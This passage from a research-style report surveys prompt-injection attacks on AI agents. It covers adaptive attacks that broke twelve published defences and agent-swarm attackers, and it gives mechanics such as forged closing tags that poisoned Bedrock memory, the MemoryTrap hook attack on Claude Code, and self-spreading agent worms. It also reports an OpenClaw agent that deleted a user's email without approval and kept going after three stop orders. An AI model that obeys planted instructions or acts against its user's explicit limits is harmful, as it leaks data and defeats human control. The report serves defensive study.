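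Sending the rules again before compliance dropped prevented the drop. Gamage estimates that compliance with a prohibition falls to half after about 11 turns for Mistral and 7 for Qwen, though the uncertainty range for Mistral is 5 to 17 turns. The longest conversations had only about 35,000 tokens, far fewer than these models can accept, so a harness that restores its rules only after compaction may do so too late. It could instead repeat them at fixed intervals or just before a consequential action. Repetition would help less against a forged operator update, which overrode some pinned rules.

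## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the obedience scores so far come from attacks written before the test began. But a supplier whose first contract fails to make the assistant forward the correspondence can write another. Trying again in this way sometimes worked even on the model that Guo and colleagues trained, which had a perfect score on fixed injections.

### Average attacks and the best attack

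A fixed test reports how often a list of attacks succeeds on average. An attacker needs only one text that works, so the success of the best text he can find matters more:

fixed test = average of success(a), over the attacks a on the list

adaptive test = maximum of success(x), over every text x the attacker tries

The average attack success rate can be near zero while the maximum is near 100%. Developers often widen this gap unintentionally by training or tuning a defence on attacks much like those in the benchmark.

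Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the search for a better text as a loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Run each against the defended system and score the result.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the search with what they revealed, and start again.

Suppose one version of the supplier's contract has no effect, and another makes the assistant look up the outside address before it stops. Neither succeeds, but the second scores higher, so the attacker bases the next version on it.

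*PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of adaptive attacker. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, and an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises the text over many queries. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested both kinds on a defence for medical question-answering systems. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3 to 14% of cases, while an attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27 to 35%. The attacker who could rewrite was also stronger without the defence, so revision may not explain the whole difference.

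Researchers usually give the attacker a lot of information about the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules, but not its weights, and receives feedback such as the defence's explanations. This follows the old security principle that a defence should still work when the attacker knows its design. The supplier would not normally see how the office assistant reacted to his contract, but he could buy the same product and practise on his own copy.

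### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the method most likely to work. One method was a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attack texts using feedback from a second model. Another was reinforcement learning, in which an attacker model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and training adjusted its weights according to its scores. They used a third method, which relied on the target model's internal calculations, against only one defence.

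| Defence | How it works | Success of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist instructions in data | 96% |
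| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 95% |

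The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on its own benchmark with its own definition of success. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase.

Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO rely on prompts. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two. Attackers commonly got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious action as a step that the user's task required. Repeating the task doesn't prevent this, because the action appears to be part of the task. A harness that delivers the email rule twice is somewhat better protected, since the rule prohibits the action outright. But the rule is still only text, and the attacker can look for a reason why it doesn't apply to this message.

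StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train models to follow a simple instruction hierarchy that ranks instructions above data. Most successful attacks on the trained defences imitated system-level messages, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. So even if an employer kept the email rule intact, put it at the highest level and used a model trained to respect that level, a persistent attacker might still get the message sent.

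Nasr and colleagues expect training to work better when it searches for new attacks against the current version of the model. Guo and colleagues did this in IH-Challenge, which came later and was not among the twelve defences.

The four detectors run outside the agent's model, so an injected instruction can't switch them off. But they classify text by its wording, and many successful attacks looked like ordinary office notices. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine notices. MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing about its second run. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about that run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker did know, because the search found instructions that applied only in the first run.

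More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes in a contest with 40 challenges. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants collectively in 100%. That comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded.

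None of the twelve defences checks the values in a proposed action against a fixed policy, as CaMeL and FIDES do. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences, including some of that general type, against adaptive attacks on five models. Fixed benchmarks often greatly overstated the protection, but some defences still worked, especially those built on system-level principles.

### INFUSE and the fixed attacks of 2026

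*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. The researchers planted 56 attacks in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives, all places an agent has to look while doing its job. Across 19 models without defences, the attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand and didn't revise them after seeing the results, so this average measures how often attacks succeed when the attacker doesn't adapt.

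To compare defences, they chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. On five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 58.2% of those runs without a defence. The averages with each defence were:

- 14.3% with a hardened prompt, which put the user's task in brackets, told the model to obey nothing else and repeated this after every tool result;
- 25.7% with delimiters that labelled each piece of outside text by its source;
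- 41.9% when a model first paraphrased the outside text to remove commands;
- 43.8% and 44.0% with two general-purpose safety classifiers, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard.

The hardened prompt, which resembles a protected rule that the harness delivers again at every step, worked best of the five but still failed about one time in seven. With it, task completion rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and fell by 16.9 for Gemma 3 12B. Four of the models ran the prompt-based defences on only seven tasks. The attacks may have succeeded more often than these figures show, because in a human review of 219 runs, the judging model had missed 24 of the 60 in which people found that the agent had complied with the attack.

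Nguyen and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it cut the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8%, a statistically significant drop. But when Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks against Meta-SecAlign in AgentDojo, they succeeded 96% of the time. The tasks differ, but the results are compatible, because training can make a model ignore most of the attacks on a list and still leave others for a search to find. For the same reason, the 14.3% success rate against the hardened prompt is probably a lower limit for a determined attacker.

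Two action checks, adapted from Progent and CaMeL for an agent that writes free-form shell commands, produced no measurable reduction. Nguyen and colleagues say this finding applies only to their own adaptations. Shell commands are hard to check because different commands can have the same effect, and a command may have no recipient field to compare with a list.

### Sixteen agents searching together

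By autumn 2026, the attacks people devised in public contests rarely worked on the best models. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) cite success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker to test whether the problem was solved.

The attacker consists of eight teams of two agents. Each agent can try 20 texts, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. The agents see the scores of the best texts so far and leave notes for one another. The test has 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated tool that the attacker wants the model to call. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the model to record blood-pressure readings. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right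 values.

The goals are harmless on purpose. A model might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, even if it would otherwise obey the web page. With a harmless goal, the test measures whether the model takes orders from outside text at all. These are the success rates with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker and with Google's protections outside the model switched off:

| Model under attack | Success within 150 queries | Success within 320 queries |
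|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

None of the three weaker Gemini models used as attackers broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries in any scenario. A developer who tested with only those attackers would have recorded a perfect score. An adaptive test can therefore also overstate a defence's strength if its attacker is weaker than those the defence later faces.

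These rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve with a harmful goal and Google's full protections in place. In a smaller comparison on AgentDojo, with malicious goals, a limit of 25 queries and those protections on, a swarm using GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. Too many conditions changed at once to tell how much the protections contributed. For the office assistant, the main test suggests that even a leading model will sometimes follow instructions planted in a contract if an attacker has spent long enough refining them. The test doesn't show whether the model would also break an explicit rule against this, because the scenarios contained no such rule.

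### Figures from the developers

Developers now publish some success rates for prompt injection attacks in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, which gives results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 15 attempts, at least one worked in 2.0% of cases for Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the same card and reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios.

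Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic is comparing its own products, although outside specialists supply some of the attacks.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the agent's environment and safeguards. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a rate of 0% after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. For an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single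 attempts in a coding environment without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The increase from 0% to 7.03% in coding environments more likely reflects a different test than a weaker model.

These numbers also do not show that Opus 5, at 2.0%, is safer than Gemini 4 Argon, at 34%. Kurakin and colleagues allowed over twenty times as many attempts, used harmless goals and did not attack any Claude model.

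### How a low rate adds up

If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1% and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. An assistant that reads outside email may face a hundred attempts at the cost of a hundred messages. At the single-attempt rate of 0.2% for Opus 5, a thousand independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of about 86%.

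Real attempts are not independent, and the departure can go either way. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates on a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independence would predict 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only

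0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.43

or 43% of them. Repeating an attack that a model reliably recognises also adds little.

Learning, by contrast, makes later queries more likely to succeed. If attacks on Gemini 4 Argon had succeeded at a constant rate per query, the success rate of 13% after 150 queries would have grown to about 26% after 320. It reached 34%, though with only 100 scenarios part of the difference could be chance. Attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash provide clearer evidence. Attackers who began each scenario with the same fixed list of strategies succeeded in 66% of scenarios within 150 queries. The rate rose to 95% when they started with no strategies but added each successful one to a list for later scenarios. An attacker who practises on one company's assistant may do better against another company's.

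A correct domain check gives the same answer on the thousandth attempt as on the first, so more attempts help the attacker only if they find something the check doesn't cover, such as the calendar invitations in the earlier example. This holds on the condition, stated in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), that the attacker knows the enforcement layer but doesn't control it.

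### Jailbreaks and rules about speech

A user attempting a jailbreak sees every reply and can revise the request immediately. Of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop this kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested both on HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful material, and got past RPO in 98% of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100%. RPO is a fixed protective prompt, so its failure is fairly direct evidence that other rules enforced only by the model may also fail.

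Attackers may not need to adapt to the defence when the model is small. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters with five light defences, including a protective system prompt. They used prompts from forums, code repositories and research papers, and added longer ones of their own. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with an elaborate chain of reasoning consistently got past them.

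For rules that code can't check, such as "never give legal advice", an operator can add a classifier, a separate model that reads the request or the reply and decides whether to block it. The user can't edit the classifier's rules.

Anthropic uses such classifiers on its Fable models to block high-risk cybersecurity work and most biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the version released in November 2026. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, an older Claude model answers instead. An organisation with a legitimate need can apply through an out-of-band channel for access to Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

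In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as equally robust. If they are, many of the blocks that disappeared were probably on harmless requests. However, the 55% figure doesn't show the false-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks. The same fall could occur in a system with a false-refusal rate of 10% or 0.1%.

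Some wrong refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company set a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. Anthropic's investigators had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that finding does not show how many less serious ones exist. The card for Opus 5.5 describes a similar margin. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so its protection depends more on the classifiers.

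An employer enforcing the rule against legal advice would face the same choice about how strict to make the classifier. A lenient classifier would let through legal advice if a user disguised the request as a question about a fictional company. A strict one might stop the assistant from telling an employee how many days' notice the supplier's contract requires.

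## What has happened in deployed systems

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting Summer Yue's email without her approval. Willison (2026) reproduces the account she posted on 23 February. Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction in the process.

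A screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, stopped it by killing all the processes there. The article puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but the posts it quotes from Yue don't include that number.

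No attacker was involved. The claim that compaction was the cause is Yue's own, not an independent finding. When another user suggested that the agent might have had instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had earlier deleted all she could find but might have missed some. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after her later messages. The harness may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have received them and not followed them.

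Pinning would have restored the instruction after compaction if the harness had first identified it as a rule, even though it was in an ordinary chat message. That might not have been enough, because when Wang and colleagues recreated a similar case, the agent sometimes deleted email even after they repeated the instruction. An action check that held every deletion until Yue approved it outside the chat would have been more reliable. So would read-only access to the mailbox, since she had asked only for suggestions.

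The agent later apologised and told Yue it had saved a hard rule to its memory that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before executing it. A saved rule might be in the model's context in later sessions, but the agent could still edit it, and nothing outside the model would enforce it.

### Poisoned memory in Amazon Bedrock and Claude Code

The best-documented attacks on product memory are researchers' demonstrations. Unit 42 demonstrated one on Amazon Bedrock, using a travel chatbot it had built with Amazon's default prompt templates and with Bedrock's optional filter, Guardrails, switched off. The attacker had no access to the chatbot and only had to persuade a user to give the chatbot a link.

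The attack targeted the summary that Bedrock has a model write at the end of each session. Bedrock's template places the conversation between two tags. The attacker's web page contained a forged closing tag, then the malicious instructions, then a forged opening tag and an invented exchange that repeated the instructions. The instructions therefore appeared to be outside the conversation, alongside the template's own text. The model included them in its summary under a made-up topic, "validation goal", and Bedrock placed that summary among the system instructions of later sessions.

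When the user came back several days later to book a trip, the agent made the booking. It also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by adding them to a web address and opening it with its page-reading tool. The user saw nothing unusual. An entry like this could remain active for up to 365 days, the longest that developers can set Bedrock to keep memories. The earlier attack on ChatGPT's macOS app worked in much the same way.

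Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock itself and reports no change to the product. Amazon says that Guardrails, with its policy against prompt attacks, provides effective protection. Unit 42 accepts that Guardrails and a default screening prompt can stop the specific attack it demonstrated. A reworded attack might get through, as reworded attacks did against the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, although they did not test Guardrails. Unit 42 also recommends restricting the domains that the page-reading tool may open. This action check would have blocked the leak even with the poisoned memory in place. The chatbot kept a separate memory for each user, so the attack reached only the data of one fictional user.

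Cisco demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, later named MemoryTrap, that starts with a more powerful attacker. A user asks Claude Code to set up a downloaded project. Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, the user agrees, and one of them runs the attacker's script during installation. In Cisco's test, the script did three things:

- It overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of such files into the system prompt.
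- It added a hook that inserted the attacker's text before every prompt, in all projects and after restarts.
- It changed the user's command-line settings so that Claude Code would switch automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it.

The researchers then asked where to store a secret key for an outside service. Claude recommended a source file that would be shared with the rest of the project, advised against the safer alternatives and gave no warning.

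Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing users' memories from the system prompt. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the researchers calls this the right fix for the path they found. The change gives planted text less authority but does not stop a script from writing to the memory files. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the machine and any script running under it, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This boundary is reasonable, because a hostile script with those rights could steal the keys directly. Memory adds persistence and a kind of harm that looks like ordinary advice. Cisco describes a proof of concept and mentions no real victims.

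The script could not normally have changed an organisation-wide instruction file, but the model would still have received the attacker's text alongside it. Hooks need similar protection because developers also use them to add action checks to Claude Code. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes vulnerabilities that let a downloaded project supply its own hooks and other settings. Opening such a project could run the attacker's commands and leak the user's Anthropic access keys. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, worked with Anthropic after reporting the problem.

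### What products keep after compaction

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, protects rules based on the type of message they are in. Its documentation page *Compaction* says that system messages are always preserved. The framework's simplest method of shortening a conversation deletes the oldest non-system messages first. Another keeps only the most recent turns, and a third has a model summarise the older ones.

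Instructions that a user gives in conversation have no such protection. In one of Microsoft's examples, the harness keeps only the last four user turns, so it drops an instruction given in the first turn when the fifth begins. The default summarising prompt lists key facts, decisions, user preferences and tool call results as things to include. It doesn't mention prohibitions, although one might be kept as a preference.

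The protection also has exceptions. Microsoft labels the feature experimental, and in the Python version the two deletion methods preserve system messages by default, a setting that a developer could presumably turn off. If a developer attaches compaction to the whole agent, the summaries can become part of the saved history, and a rule that a summary omitted may be missing from later sessions too. Microsoft recommends a different attachment point for developers who want to keep the original history. These settings have no effect when a service stores the conversation, as OpenAI's Responses interface does by default. A Microsoft blog post (2026) points out that developers can't control compaction in that case, though they also don't have to think about it.

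Pydantic AI, another toolkit, can receive the conversation history, including an earlier summary, from a user's own software. According to Pydantic, the toolkit accepts the summary but never replaces the system prompt with it, and sends the system prompt to the model with every request. A user could therefore forge a summary without removing the operator's rules. Cloudflare's agent toolkit puts some changeable text in the system prompt. An example in its documentation includes a block of facts learned during conversation, marked "writable", that is visible there on every turn. This is convenient for remembering preferences such as dark mode, but it resembles the arrangement that Anthropic abandoned after MemoryTrap.

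In Claude Code, the file a rule is in determines what happens to it after compaction. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation and *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), a blog post that summarises it.

| Text | After compaction | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Reloaded from disk | Anyone who can edit the project |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule limited to certain files | Summarised with the conversation, then reloaded when Claude next reads a matching file | Anyone who can edit the project |
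| The user's own CLAUDE.md, which applies to all projects | Reloaded with other start-up material | The user |
| Automatic memory | Reloaded from disk | Claude, and the user |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a folder of contracts has its own CLAUDE.md, which forbids sending the contents outside the company. The rule loads when Claude reads a contract. After a compaction, the summary may still include the contract's main points but only paraphrase the rule, or omit it. The full rule doesn't reload until Claude reads another file in that folder. If a rule must persist, Anthropic advises moving it to the project's main file or removing the setting that limits it to certain files.

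Reloading also restores anything an attacker has written to the file. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the main CLAUDE.md and the automatic memory in the same way, even though people write the first and Claude writes the second.

Some stronger protections have started to reach products. Microsoft now offers FIDES, the system of trust and secrecy labels described earlier, as a component of Agent Framework. The company said when announcing it that most agents in production rely on either a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted items, but it gave no count.

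### Security rules without a matching control

Shah and Kathrotia cite a more specific but narrower finding that 84–96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching "harness control". The figure is derived from Yan's study of CLAUDE.md files, in which 4–16% of the rules had a match, counting only controls built into Claude Code. Hooks are also part of the harness, so some of the unmatched rules may have been enforced by code.

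Yan collected the 481 files through GitHub's code search in August 2026. The search returns at most 1,000 results, ranked by relevance, so the sample is not random. A program then picked out 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must", "never" or "only". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules and compared each with a fixed list of Claude Code's documented controls. A control counted as a match only if it covered the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and who had to approve it.

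Two security practitioners independently labelled 180 of the lines without seeing the model's answers. Their work explains the wide range in the result:

- The model found a matching control for 16.6% of the rules.
- One practitioner, using a loose standard, arrived at an estimate of 14.3%.
- Under the strict standard that the two practitioners settled on together, the estimate was 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%.

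Only about 35% of the matches the model reported met the strict standard. It often counted a control as a match when the control could block the right command but couldn't express the condition attached to that command. For example, a setting can block the command that publishes a software package, but it can't allow the command only when the team is making a release.

Conditions that depend on the user's approval are easier to enforce. Yan counts "commit and push only when asked" as a match, because Claude Code can be set to ask before running those commands. Yue's instruction to the OpenClaw agent also depended on her approval. If her software had offered a permission prompt for deleting email, the prompt could have enforced the instruction even after the model had lost the text.

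Most projects in the sample are small and recent. More than half of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and 93% of the security rules came from repositories created in 2025 or 2026. Larger companies may configure their agents more carefully. On a second collection of files, the model found matches for 25.1% of the rules, but nobody checked its labels by hand. Yan proposes that coding agents show, beside each rule, whether a control enforces it.

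### Files that agents load and can also write

Some agents run on a schedule. Every so often the harness wakes the agent and loads a file of pending tasks, which the agent itself keeps up to date. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, show how an attacker could use such a file to spread instructions from one agent to the next:

1. The attacker posts a message in a channel that the agent reads.
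2. The agent copies the instructions, perhaps in its own words, into its task file.
3. At the next scheduled run, the harness loads the file and the model follows it.
4. The agent posts a message containing the instructions to a shared channel.
5. Another agent reads the message and does the same.

The researchers analysed the source code of three open-source agent frameworks, which they do not name because the developers were still working on fixes. They found 31 files or similar stores that the agent could write to and that were later loaded into the model's context. In each framework, one message infected a chain of three agents with no further human action. The infection also spread along a chain of agents from different frameworks. In another test, an agent with few permissions passed the instructions to one that could run commands, and the second agent carried them out.

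The researchers ran all of this on their own accounts and machines. The two models they report, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instructions every time, but both are old and small by the standards of late 2026. Switching off messaging stopped the spread but left the instructions in the file, while switching off file writing kept the instructions out of the file but let them spread.

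Of the 31 stores, 26 fed into the user's part of the prompt and five into the system prompt. Planted text worked better in the user's part, though the paper describes the two rates only as "high" and "lower". It suggests this is because models treat a user's message as a direct command and give more weight to recent text. If that holds for other products, moving memory out of the system prompt, as Anthropic did, may help less than the instruction hierarchy would suggest, depending on where the memory goes instead.

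The proposed defence treats different files differently. Files that define the agent's identity and policies are sealed: the agent can't write to them, and changes come only through a trusted administrative channel. This is a protected tier in the sense used here. For lasting memory, Zha and Wang keep two stores. The agent can write freely to a store of candidates, which the harness never loads automatically. An entry c moves to the trusted store only if it passes five tests:

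Promote(c) = Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

The entry must fit a fixed format, come from a permitted source and apply to a permitted area, and its authority and lifetime must stay within set limits. Code in the harness, which the paper calls the runtime, checks these requirements, so the model can propose a memory but can't approve it. In the office, "Anna likes short summaries" could pass as a preference. "Copy the supplier on every invoice" would fail because the format doesn't allow free-form instructions about future actions. The supplier's false claim that its domain belongs to the company might fit a format for facts, so the source check would have to reject it.

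Two further restrictions cover ordinary files and outside text. The harness won't load a file containing untrusted material while the agent can take risky actions. Once the agent has read untrusted text, the harness blocks risky actions or sends them to a person for approval. Zha and Wang prove that together these restrictions stop a worm of this type, if the harness controls every relevant read and action and never loses track of which files are untrusted. Their proof assumes that the harness blocks risky actions outright, so an employee who approved an infected message could still pass the worm on.

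The researchers tried the defence on one framework, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They say it didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they give no task completion figures. The rules look restrictive for an office, because using an email tool counts as a risky action. After reading the supplier's contract, the assistant would need approval to send Anna the summary.

### Limits of the incident record

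Nobody publishes how many agents have compacted a session that contained a user's rule, so Yue's experience can't be turned into a failure rate. One lost rule per thousand sessions would call for a very different response from one per ten million. Laboratory studies of compaction can give a rate, but only for sessions that researchers chose or built.

Two database entries on the OpenClaw case go back to the same person's account, so they aren't independent evidence of what happened. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on one press report, and an editor created the entry almost four months after the event. It says that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, whose text is generated by AI from news coverage, says that the agent deleted hundreds.

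That account spread partly because of her job. An office worker who lost the same emails might have told only the IT department. The victim of a successful memory attack might not notice anything to report. The Bedrock chatbot, for example, appeared to work normally while it leaked the booking. Cases where a protected rule or an action check prevented harm also rarely become news.

A demonstration shows that an attack can work in the configuration the researchers chose, and Unit 42 tested with the optional filter off. Some researchers also have a commercial interest in the subject. Unit 42's article, for example, recommends several of its parent company's security products. Neither Unit 42 nor Cisco reports a real victim, but the attacks they describe were designed to go unnoticed, so this is only weak evidence that nobody has used them.
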